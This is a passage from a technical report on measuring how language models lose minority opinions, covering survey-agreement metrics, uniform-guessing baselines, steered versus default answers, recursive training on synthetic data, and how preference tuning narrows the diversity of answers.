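The reversed model has exactly the same spread as the human answers but the lowest Wasserstein score. In the last row, which matters most for tail loss, a model that never gives the answer chosen by one person in ten still scores 0.93 on the Wasserstein measure. The Jensen-Shannon score penalises the missing answer more and puts this model slightly below the uniform guesser. Neither score can be used to tell which answer is missing, so rare options must still be counted directly.

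### The uniform guesser in real surveys

A model with no information about a population can score well if that population's opinions are evenly divided. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared models with 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. When they asked a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model to state percentages without naming a country, its answers scored 0.888 against Mongolia, the second-highest score, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Uniform guessing would have scored 0.863, because opinion there is nearly evenly spread. The same model scored 0.892 against the United States, where uniform guessing would have scored 0.800.

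An evaluator can correct for this by reporting how much the model closes the gap between uniform guessing and a perfect match. By this measure, the Olmo model closes 46% of the gap for the United States but only 18% for Mongolia. *SimBench* (2025) builds the correction into its score, which is 0 for uniform guessing and 100 for a perfect match. The best of the 45 models it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero.

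The uniform guesser also casts doubt on the OpinionQA finding, by Santurkar and colleagues, that base models matched American opinion better than models tuned with human feedback. Among the base models, ada, one of the smallest models they tested, agreed most closely with every income group and political ideology. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the models it tested tended to choose whichever option was labelled "A", and that base models' answers were close to uniform after averaging over every order of the options. Ada's lead may therefore come from near-uniform answers rather than from any information about public opinion.

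The tuned models, by contrast, put too much probability on a single answer. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% on one option. Durmus and colleagues saw the same concentration in an Anthropic model when they asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

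A separate measure of spread distinguishes the two failures. *Speak vs. Know* uses normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when it is spread evenly across the options. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* divides the probability that two of the model's answers match by the probability that two people's answers match. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as the human data. Three of the paper's four models showed mode collapse, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the ratios for all four close to 1.

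### Three ways to read a model's distribution

The quickest method is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the option labels, such as "A" and "B", as the next token. This needs only one call per question, but some developers do not release these probabilities. The first token may also poorly predict what the model would write in a full reply.

In repeated sampling, the evaluator asks the model the same question many times and counts the answers. If the model replies with a single letter at temperature 1, the counts approach the token probabilities, so sampling adds the most information when the replies are free text. Finding rare answers takes many samples, about 30 for an answer that the model gives 10% of the time.

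The sampling temperature also affects the result. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) lists earlier studies that used temperatures from 0 to 1, and itself uses 0.7. At 0.7, a model that had learned the 30/40/20/10 split perfectly would give the fourth answer about 6% of the time instead of 10%, because of the test's temperature setting.

The third method asks the model to state the percentages directly. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared it with token probabilities and with a form of sampling where the model writes 30 answers in one reply. Unlike in 30 separate calls, the model can see its earlier answers and balance them. The researchers asked models to represent particular groups on questions about politics, values and books. The table gives the average total variation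 distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the group's, so lower is better.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Uniform guessing | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

Token probabilities did worse than uniform guessing for every model, while stated percentages did best. Part of the error in the middle column is unavoidable, since even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. Raising the temperature reduced the error of GPT-4's token probabilities to 0.273, but Llama's only to 0.469. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, which cannot help when the model has ranked the options wrongly.

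Meister and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result, even though it favours using stated percentages. GPT-4 scored 0.204 on two of the three datasets, slightly better than the 0.250 scored by crowdworkers who guessed other people's answers (lower is better). But people are known to misjudge the opinions of their political opponents, so slightly outperforming them is a low standard.

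### Stating a distribution and answering in line with it

Asking for percentages turns an opinion question into a factual question about a population. A model can report that 10% of people hold a view and still never produce that view when asked for an opinion. Meister and colleagues call this the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Jang and colleagues' test of GPT-4o with a 70/30 split is an extreme case of it.

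Liu and colleagues asked three models to answer as a typical person from each country. The answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer with the highest token probability on 37% of questions. Stated percentages scored higher overall (0.843 to 0.875, against 0.765 to 0.804 for token probabilities), but their top answers were about as accurate. They scored higher because of how they were distributed across the answer options. When no country was named, human answers had an average normalised entropy of 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities.

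Liu and colleagues combined the two in a weighted average that keeps the shape of the stated percentages but usually has the same top answer as the token probabilities. Across six models and three datasets, agreement on the top answer rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the total variation distance from human opinion also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338. The weighted average may be useful for simulating a survey but is less useful for detecting tail loss, because it adds back minority answers that the model may never give to a user.

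Tuning can move the two abilities in opposite directions. *Emulate or Estimate?* compares three base models with their tuned versions on 59 economic questions from Pew, for the general public and six groups. In one test, the models answered freely as interview participants, and another model assigned each reply to a survey option. In the other, the models stated percentages. The paper reports the Wasserstein distance without dividing it by N − 1, so the table shows its averages converted to the score used above.

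| Model | Free answers, base | Free answers, tuned | Stated, base | Stated, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.91 |
| Uniform guessing | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

In free answers, the tuned models did no better than uniform guessing or did worse, even at a temperature of 1.5. The base models beat uniform guessing in 20 of 21 comparisons. This is better evidence than OpinionQA's that base models carry real information about human opinion, because the free answers had no option labels to favour. However, the base models beat uniform guessing in only 11 of the 21 comparisons when measured by total variation distance, which ignores the order of the options.

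The gap between a model's stated distribution and its sampled answers also depends on what the model was trained to do. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models came closer to human behaviour when they stated a distribution, but models trained on data about human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when it stated percentages.

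The main measure of tail loss should therefore be the answers the model gives at the temperature its users get. The percentages it states when asked how common each view is help to show what was lost. If a model can still report that a minority view exists and how common it is, the information has survived training and only the behaviour has changed. A model that can do neither has probably lost some of the information too.

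### Answer format and open answers

Changing the question format can reverse a ranking of models. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked three small models 158 OpinionQA questions about gender in three formats. The models chose from the original options, rated their agreement with a statement based on each option, or answered freely. Mistral 7B was the closest of the three to human opinion with the original options and in free answers, but the furthest away with agreement ratings. Gemma 3 12B showed the reverse pattern.

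Rating agreement with each answer is different from choosing one. A model might rate its agreement with four statements at 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Rescaled to add up to 1, these ratings become 45%, 25%, 20% and 10%, which looks like a divided public even though the model clearly prefers one answer. Merzlyakova and colleagues attribute part of the rating format's better match with human opinion to this rescaling.

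The order of the options also affected all three models. No single order was best, but results generally got worse when "Refused" came first, so an evaluator should average over several orders. Merzlyakova and colleagues judge that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets have a natural order. For options such as "men are better", "women are better" and "no difference", the Wasserstein distance depends on an arbitrary numbering, so the Jensen-Shannon distance is the safer choice.

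Free-text answers are more realistic than multiple-choice ones, because people rarely ask a chatbot to pick a letter, but they are harder to score. *Emulate or Estimate?* checked its automatic judge against an expert and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Judging errors matter most for rare views. If a judge wrongly assigned 5% of replies to the minority position, a model that had lost that position would still appear to express it one time in twenty.

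A free reply may also contain several opinions, so *More Is Not More* (2026) splits replies to 100 open-ended questions into single opinions before measuring their diversity. Comparing the results with public opinion would require human replies to the same questions, split and coded the same way.

Free-text answers are also harder to match to human ones than multiple-choice answers are. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on OpinionQA, and its average Wasserstein distance on unseen questions fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Jo then used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read", with answers from 100 people. Before tuning, none of the model's answers matched any human answer on about 30% of questions. After tuning, this still happened on 20% of unseen questions,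 and the average total variation distance was 0.67.

### Objections to surveys as a reference

Survey data becomes outdated as public opinion changes. *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* (2024) compares five recent waves of a German election survey with earlier ones, and in most cases the answers differ more as the gap in time grows. The Pew data in *Emulate or Estimate?* dates from 2019, while the models it tests were trained on text up to 2024 or 2025, so some of their apparent error could be real change in public opinion. Where a survey has several waves, the difference between the last two gives an idea of how much disagreement time alone can produce. The survey's age matters less when comparing successive models, because all of them are measured against the same data.

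Another objection is that fixed options force people and models to express views they may not hold. A respondent who has never thought about a question may still tick a box, and a model that would normally decline to take sides has to choose a letter. Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1–2% in their multiple-choice tests, even for models whose developers had encouraged them not to take a stance on contentious issues. It helps to report "don't know" answers and refusals separately, and to repeat some questions in free text, but neither step recovers opinions missing from the survey's options.

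The most serious objection is that a model can agree with the public and still be wrong. If 30% of people believe a false claim, a model should not repeat it 30% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues make a similar point about racist views, and describe OpinionQA as a probe that should not be "indiscriminately optimized". An evaluator can reduce the problem by leaving out questions with a factual answer and applying the earlier rules about harmful content. Whether a model's default answers should match any population is a separate question, but comparing them with survey results can still show that the model has stopped expressing a common view.

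### Opinion agreement over generations

No published experiment appears to track agreement with surveyed opinion over generations of recursive training. The studies above compare separate models, or one model before and after tuning.

The nearest evidence comes from *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), which trained chains of small models on political tweets written by earlier models. Over the generations, the share of politically neutral tweets rose while the share about other subjects rose only slightly, so the models kept writing about politics but became less strongly partisan. If survey answers changed in the same way, the options at both ends of a scale would become rarer, and the average position might hardly move. But writing tweets differs from answering a survey, and the experiment did not compare the models with a surveyed population.

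*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured gender bias instead of opinion. Its models identified people's occupations from short biographies. Under recursive training, the gap in accuracy between men's and women's biographies generally grew before scores on a general knowledge test fell much. With human-written training text, the gap stayed roughly level. This is a reason to expect that a model's treatment of groups of people can change before its general performance declines, but it is little evidence of how fast minority opinions would disappear.

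To calculate what such an experiment would have to detect, suppose a model starts with the 30/40/20/10 split and goes through replacement, again sampling at temperature 0.8.

| Generation | Share of the fourth answer | 1 − W/(N − 1) | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | 10% | 1.00 | 30% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.98 | 32% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 0.94 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.89 | 49% |

By the fifth generation, the fourth answer has lost more than nine-tenths of its share, but the agreement score is still above the 0.87 that uniform guessing would score. Real models would start further from the human distribution of answers, which could make the decline harder to see. An experiment that reported only average agreement could miss the loss of a minority opinion almost entirely.

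## Choosing between default answers and steered answers as the test target

Matching a surveyed population is only one way for a model to handle disagreement between people. A default answer is what a model gives when the prompt contains only the question. A steered answer follows an added instruction, such as to argue for a particular view or answer as a member of a stated group. Steerability is how well a model can produce a stated group's views, or another distribution, when asked. A model can do well on default answers and badly on steered ones, or the reverse, so an evaluator has to decide which to test.

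### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can represent people who disagree:

- Under Overton pluralism, a model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
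- Under steerable pluralism, a model faithfully reflects a stated value, school of thought or group when someone asks it to.
- Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. This is the distributional alignment of the previous section.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their invented survey, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access. They describe three imaginary models, each of which passes a different one of the tests and fails the other two.

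| Model | Default replies | Replies to a request to argue for current access | Test it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describes all three positions, but always picks broad expansion if it has to choose | Describes all three positions again | Overton |
| B | Always favours broad expansion | Argues well for current access | Steerable |
| C | Favours one position per reply, in a 50/30/20 split | Ignores the request and keeps to the 50/30/20 split | Distributional |

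The Overton test can miss the rarest views, depending on which answers count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping their answers and setting a minimum level of support. If the minimum is 5%, a model could lose an answer that 3% of people give and its score wouldn't change. But without a minimum, the model may give a fringe claim as much space as a well-supported one. It could reduce that problem by stating how much support each view has.

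Researchers have done much less work on testing for Overton pluralism than for distributional or steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that specified both a kind of pluralism and a surveyed population, and counted 38 combinations of the two. Eighteen concerned distributional pluralism, 16 concerned steerable pluralism, and four concerned Overton pluralism. None of those four examined a particular country or subgroup.

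### The case for testing defaults

Few people are likely to add an instruction such as "answer as a rural conservative" to an ordinary question, so most will read the default answer. Steering also requires the user to know that another view exists. Someone who has never heard of an unusual treatment or a minority reading of a law can't ask the model to defend it.

A steered test is also easier to pass because the request supplies part of the missing content, as the photographs of people with glasses did in the face-image experiment. A model that can argue for current street access on request may never mention that position on its own.

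### The case for testing steerability

A model whose answers perfectly match the distribution of opinions in a population still gives each user an arbitrary opinion. If 10% of people hold a view, one user in ten hears it from the model, and no user can see that the answers as a whole match a survey. Sorensen and colleagues consider distributional pluralism useful for simulating a population or studying a culture, but they note that random variation is undesirable where behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support.

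A good default distribution can also hide serious errors about who holds which view. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose option A. A model that reverses the groups still gives A half the time overall, which is correct, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. The error would show up only in a test that prompts the model for each group's answers.

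The developers' own aims are another reason to test steering. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that request from what it thinks they want to hear. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer gives both supporters' and critics' arguments.

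Anthropic wants its Claude models to avoid unsolicited political opinions and lean towards balanced information. Both companies therefore want something close to Overton pluralism by default on political questions, and OpenAI explicitly wants steerability too. Neither policy requires the model to express each opinion as often as the public does. A model that followed either policy perfectly would do badly on a test that forced it to choose one survey option, so a fairer test of its defaults would check which views its balanced replies include. These policies are aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet them.

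Before each launch, Anthropic tests whether Claude treats opposing political views equally well. A model would score poorly if it defended one position at length and gave the other a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. These scores are good evidence that the models balance the positions in the test prompts, but a model could treat two main positions equally and never mention a third.

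The default also depends on where an evaluator tests the model. Anthropic adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai. An evaluator who uses the same model through the API, without those instructions, may be testing a default that Claude.ai users never see.

### Steering with demographic labels

People usually steer a model towards a group by naming the group in the prompt, for example with "Imagine you are a woman". Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested this on 92 questions from three surveys, with 15 models and three ways of obtaining a distribution. To score agreement, they used the Wasserstein measure from the previous section, multiplied by 100.

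They also tried calibration, which uses human survey data to correct the model's distribution. Suppose the model gives four options shares of 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, while people give them 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. Each option provides one training pair, such as 60% and 25%. The researchers fit a regression to many such pairs to predict the human share from the model's share. They then apply the regression to questions outside the training set and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

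The table gives average scores for the most powerful model in each of five families.

| Source of the distribution | No group named | Group named | No group, calibrated | Group, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 80.1 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Same prompt, five answers | 64.0 | 64.0 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Five paraphrased prompts | 64.1 | 66.4 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

Naming the group made little difference on average, but individual scores changed a lot in both directions. With paraphrased prompts on the World Values Survey, it raised Claude 3.5's score from 46.5 to 61.0 and lowered a small Olmo 2 model's score from 75.3 to 58.3. The figures in the two lower rows are also rough, because samples of five answers can't show a distribution precisely.

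Calibration helped far more consistently. Across all 15 models, it improved agreement in 94.8% of settings, by an average of 16.3 points, but it made agreement worse for some groups. One to ten human distributions could be enough to train the calibration.

Part of this gain probably comes from flattening the distribution rather than from better information about opinion. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 calibrated results without a named group are exactly 80.3, even though they come from four different models whose original scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. The regression probably gave every option about the same share, whatever the model had answered. As the previous section showed, uniform guessing can score well on this measure.

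Calibration is useful for estimating public opinion but is a poor test of tail loss. It corrects the researcher's estimate and leaves the model unchanged, so users still receive the original answers. It can also hide a missing view. If the regression turns a share of 0% into 5%, an option that the model never chooses will appear in the calibrated results.

### Steering with examples

A user can also steer a model by showing it examples, such as a person's earlier answers. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared how well the base and assistant versions of three models predicted further answers from such examples. Assistant tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On tests of general ability with the same kind of prompt, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and reduced it in two. Tuned models can evidently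 still use examples, but they are worse at predicting answers that depend on a particular person or an unfamiliar distribution, possibly because tuning gives them strong priors that a few examples cannot override.

The researchers then developed Spectrum Tuning, which fine-tunes a base model on task descriptions, each followed by many valid outputs in random order. The tasks include predicting one person's opinions and drawing numbers from a distribution. The model trains on each output only once. Because it can't reliably predict which valid output comes next, it does best by learning how likely each one is.

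The next table shows results for individual respondents to the World Values Survey. The researchers kept the survey's data out of the training set. The first figure in each cell is how often the model's top guess was right. The second is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's real answers, calculated from the reported loss.

| Model family | Base model | Assistant version | Spectrum Tuning |
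|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1%, 22% | 40.4%, 1.7% | 42.6%, 26% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1%, 18% | 40.6%, 1.3% | 44.3%, 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6%, 21% | 39.4%, 17% | 41.7%, 24% |

The top guesses hardly changed, but the assistant versions of Gemma and Qwen often assigned almost no probability to the answer the person actually gave. An evaluator who scored only top guesses would have missed this. A steered test therefore also needs to measure the full distribution of answers, because a model can still reproduce a group's most common opinion after it has stopped reflecting the disagreement within that group.

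Across 15 multiple-choice comparisons, Spectrum Tuning matched the base model's accuracy in ten, improved it in three and reduced it in two. Further training apparently does not have to reduce steerability. But the method does not train on chat conversations, so it is unclear whether a full chat assistant could remain as steerable.

### Matching people in a particular setting

A model can also learn to follow different human distributions in different settings without an explicit instruction. In *PolyAlign*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) sorted English and Chinese conversations by language, type of exchange, type of reply and length. Their version of SFT gives each category equal total weight, so that common kinds of conversation do not dominate. A second stage combines preference tuning with a penalty for replies whose features differ from those of human replies in the same category.

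They tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters in both languages. One of the two stages had the best combined score for usefulness and naturalness in seven of the eight cases. But plain SFT came closest to the distribution of human text in all four English cases, and the second stage was further from it than the weighted SFT in all eight cases. These results are about the style of replies and are not direct evidence about opinions.

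The penalty also shows how a method for matching human writing can remove its extremes. By default, it treats the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of each feature as normal. For sentence length, that excludes the fifth of human replies with the shortest or longest sentences, so the model learns to avoid writing like them even though people do.

A steered model may give the right answers without applying the requested values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that models reached similar accuracy on one kind of organisational decision even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's policy. Evaluators should therefore include questions where the requested values lead to a different answer from the model's default, and check the reasons the model gives.

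### Why recursive training acts mainly on defaults

The choice of test matters more under recursive training, because default answers probably make up most of the text that later models learn from. The argument has four steps:

1. Most users ask questions without steering the model, so most replies are defaults.
2. Some of these replies enter the next model's training data, alongside whatever human writing the developer keeps.
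3. A view that the first model gives only on request is therefore much rarer in the synthetic data than among people.
4. With few examples to learn from, the next model may be unable to express the view well even on request.

To illustrate the third step, suppose 10% of people hold a certain view. A model expresses it in 1% of default replies and in 95% of replies to users who ask for it, but only one in every 500 replies is to such a request. The view's share of all replies is then (0.998 × 1%) + (0.002 × 95%), or about 1.2%. The model's almost perfect steerability adds only 0.2 percentage points.

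If the next model's training data contains 100 of these replies and no human text on the question, there is a 30% chance that none of them expresses the view. With 100 human answers instead, the chance would be less than 0.01%.

This argument is an inference from how synthetic data enters training, and none of the steering experiments above tested it over several generations. The last step is the least certain, because a model can often construct an argument for a view from related text. Accumulating data instead of replacing it would also keep the original human examples. Developers also sometimes steer a model when they generate data, as the PleIAs researchers did when they varied the type and style of their questions.

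A balanced default could even protect rare views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to present several reasonable views. If every reply about car-free streets describes all three positions, the least popular one appears in 100% of the synthetic replies, although only 20% of people hold it. A model trained on this text would learn that the position exists, but mainly through another model's summary, so the reasons and wording of the people who hold it could still disappear.

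### Reporting both scores and the gap

Defaults should remain the main target for measuring tail loss. Steered answers, like the stated percentages in the previous section, help to show whether the model has lost a view completely or only stopped volunteering it. An evaluator can report three numbers for each view:

- The default score is the view's share of default answers divided by its share among people, up to a maximum of 1.
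- The steered score is the share of requests for the view that produce a reply which people who hold it accept as fair.
- The gap is the steered score minus the default score.

The table shows invented results for a view that 10% of people hold.

| Model | Share of default answers | Default score | Steered score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 8% | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Successor A | 1% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
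| Successor B | 1% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Successor A has almost stopped giving the view but can still express it, so a change in its instructions might bring the view back. Successor B has also lost most of its ability to express the view, and its developer may need to add human text that contains it. The gap between default and steered scores is nearly the same for successor B as for the first model, so it is hard to interpret without both scores. If the inference about recursion is right, a series of models could pass through A's condition before reaching B's, and a growing gap would be an early warning of that loss.

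A model that gives balanced replies needs a different default score, for which the evaluator can use the share of replies that describe the view accurately, without dividing by the share of people who hold it. The report should also include the raw share of replies that give the view, because a model that gave a view half the time when only 10% of people hold it would still have a default score of 1.

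For the steered score, some requests should name the view and others should name only the group that holds it. A model that succeeds when given the view but fails when given only the group can still express the view but doesn't associate it with that group. The requests should leave out the arguments for the view, so that the model has to supply them.

For content that a developer wants to remove, such as instructions for making biological weapons, both rates should be low. If the rate is low by default but high on request, the model still has the knowledge and anyone who asks can get it.

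## Telling preference-tuning losses from synthetic-data losses

A falling default score shows that a model has stopped giving a view, but not which part of training is responsible. The developer may have used more model-written text, or may have tuned the model harder towards answers that raters like. These causes need different remedies. Extra human text will not help much if preference tuning suppresses the minority answer again at the end of training. Better preference data may do little for an answer that the synthetic data never contained.

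### What preference tuning does to a distribution

In RLHF, training raises a model's expected reward but charges a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the same model before this stage. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two, so a small β allows large changes. For each prompt, the distribution with the highest reward after the penalty is:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

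Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y, r(y) is the answer's reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and π*. That divergence is zero only when the two match, so π* is the only distribution that maximizes the objective. DPO's target distribution has the same form.

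Suppose a reference model splits 60/40 between two answers, the reward is 0.5 higher for the majority answer, and β is 0.1. The odds in favour of the majority answer grow by a factor of exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, from 1.5 to about 223. The minority answer falls from 40% to about 0.4%. It would fall only to 20% with β at 0.5, and to 29% with β at 1.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual way to turn comparisons into rewards, a reward gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the majority answer only 62% of the time, yet the model almost always gives that answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes it. As β approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward, however small its lead.

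Preference tuning changes an answer's probability according to its reward, not its rarity. If an answer starts at 3% and its reward is 0.5 higher than the alternative's, the same calculation gives it a final probability of 82%. The formula describes the end point of perfect training, so a model whose training stops early will have moved less from its starting probabilities.

### Raters' bias towards typical text

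The reward itself may favour common answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people prefer familiar and predictable text, and calls this typicality bias. It models the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under a base model. When α is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

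To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, so raters tended to rate the more predictable answer as more helpful.

Putting this reward into the formula raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. If several answers are equally useful, only that exponent changes their relative probabilities, which has the same effect as sampling at a lower temperature.

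The evidence that the bias exists is stronger than the evidence about how much mode collapse it explains. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7, which would cut an answer's probability from 40% to about 6%. But the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For a 100-token reply, a reward based on that average gives an exponent of only about 1.06 on the probability of the whole reply, so the large exponent applies directly only to one-token answers.

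### Different causes with the same result

Resampling removes rare items by chance, whether or not raters like them, while preference tuning removes low-reward answers, even if they are common. The table compares these effects with those of sharpened synthetic data.

| Cause | Answers that become rarer | Effect of a larger training set |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Rare ones, by chance | Loss shrinks |
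| Sharpened synthetic data | All those less common than the top answer | Loss remains |
| Preference tuning | Those with lower rewards | Loss remains |
| Preference tuning with typicality bias | Those less typical than the top answer, if equally useful | Loss remains |

Sharpening and typicality bias can produce exactly the same distribution, in which case no test of the final answers could tell them apart. For example, three generations of replacement at temperature 0.8 raise the original probabilities to the power 1.25³, or 1.95, which reduces an answer's probability from 10% to 1.4%. One round of preference tuning with α equal to 0.95β has the same effect.

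Losses caused by chance are easier to identify because they shrink as the training set grows. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* distinguishes this finite-sample error from the effects of the preference objective, which persist with any amount of preference data. It also proves that a model's diversity, measured by the probability that two answers match, can differ from people's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. If that divergence is 0.01, the two probabilities differ by at most 10 percentage points.

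The paper's experiments also show that SFT does not inherently push a model towards one answer. On programming problems, fine-tuning on human solutions moved models towards the human level of variety, whether they began above or below it. An evaluator can therefore repeat a training run with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. A loss of diversity that keeps shrinking as examples are added probably comes from limited samples, while one that levels off points to the source of the data or to the reward.

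### Losses by stage in Olmo 3

In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues published the most detailed account here of where diversity disappears during post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model through three lines of training:

- The Think line began with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
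- The Instruct line took the Think model after SFT and fine-tuned it again on about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including three GPT models. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- The RL-Zero line applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six versions with different rewards.

The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested questions. The table shows changes in mean embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the tasks.

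| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line's −38 is relative to the base model, but this SFT started from a model that had already lost 62% of the base's diversity. The second round of SFT therefore raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources is the likely reason, though retraining a collapsed model may itself affect diversity.

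The loss was especially large on PRISM, a set of questions that people in many countries wrote about values and disputed topics. Both assistant lines ended 78% below the base model on it.

| Line | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.091 |
| Instruct | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| RL-Zero | 0.408 | none | none | 0.367 to 0.400 |

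These distances do not show which opinions disappeared. On the contradiction-based NLI measure, the final Think model's PRISM answers still tended to contradict one another, while the Instruct model's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several points of view or simple inconsistency.

Some loss of diversity is welcome because it removes errors. To measure how much of the loss was of this kind, the researchers compared the spread of all 16 answers with the spread of the correct ones. On a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the loss remained among the correct answers, so most of it was real narrowing. The figure was 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming test and under 10% on another. The calculation covered six tasks with checkable answers but not PRISM, so the 78% fall on PRISM may include some removal of incoherent base-model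 text.

The researchers also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. On PRISM, the final model's distance rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, which suggests that the narrowing is in the weights rather than caused by reasoning before answering. The paper reports that diversity did not recover on any task, but its diversity figures for summaries roughly doubled, while quality fell sharply.

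### Why the stages do not separate the causes

Two other models wrote the answers in the Think line's SFT data, so SFT was itself a round of training on synthetic data. Attributing the 62% to SFT and the 4% to preference tuning therefore doesn't show how much diversity the model lost through the teachers' narrow output and how much through learning to act as an assistant. Separating the two would require a version fine-tuned on human answers to the same prompts.

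The DPO stage has a similar problem, because its preference pairs also expose the model to synthetic text. The stage used delta learning, which forms each pair from the answers of a stronger and a weaker model. In one set-up described in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated the preferred answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter one generated the rejected answers.

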